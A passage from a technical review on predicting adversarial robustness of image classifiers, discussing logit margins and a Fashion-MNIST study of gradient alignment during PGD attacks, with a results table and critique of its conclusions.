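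Ngnawé and colleagues found a strong correlation between logit margins and distances to the decision boundary in a range of robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Where the correlation was too weak, they trained a predictor to estimate a replacement margin from the network's internal features.

This is encouraging for predicting which individual images an attack will defeat with little compute, since computing a margin takes one forward pass and no backward pass. It is less encouraging for using the gradient, because if the margin already orders the images well, the gradient norm can only refine that order, and a loss gradient that predicts failures may do so because it depends on the margin.

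Margins alone can't be used to compare networks, because doubling all the logits doubles every margin without changing any image's distance to the decision boundary. The comparison needs the ratio of the margin to its gradient, or some other way to put the logits on a common scale. Even within one network, a correct ranking of images by vulnerability doesn't give the threshold between those that fail at 8/255 and those that survive. Finding that threshold requires running a real attack on a sample of images.

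### Gradients along the path of an attack

A predictor could also use the gradients that PGD computes at each step. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether such measurements indicate how robust a network is. The test used three small networks, each with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, that classified 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 (about 26/255 and 51/255).

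| Training | Clean accuracy (percent) | PGD-20 accuracy at 0.1 (percent) | PGD-20 accuracy at 0.2 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Durgule recorded the loss, the gradients and the predicted label at every step for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Durgule uses "gradient alignment" to mean the cosine between the gradients at successive PGD steps, as in Zou and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning. GradAlign uses a different measure.

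The two adversarially trained networks had almost the same average loss at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point difference in their accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness. But the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are to be expected. The result shows only that measurements at one budget may not predict robustness at twice that budget. This is still relevant to first-order analysis, which uses an even smaller region to predict the effect of a large change.

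At the first step, gradient alignment averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust network trained at 0.2. In FGSM training, a fall in alignment usually accompanies a collapse in robustness, so an evaluator who relied on that pattern here would have judged the wrong network to be more robust. Zou and colleagues' networks had very different cosines but nearly equal AutoAttack accuracy. Both studies suggest that the stability of the gradient during an attack is a better predictor of how PGD will proceed than of whether an adversarial example exists.

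The step at which each image was first misclassified separated the networks best. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20. This measurement is hardly an independent predictor, because the share of images that are never misclassified is the accuracy under that run of PGD.

The networks, images and budgets are very different from those in the standard CIFAR-10 test, and Durgule did not run AutoAttack. The study includes only two adversarially trained networks, so it can provide a counterexample to the idea that high alignment means high robustness, but it can't show how often the idea fails at 8/255.
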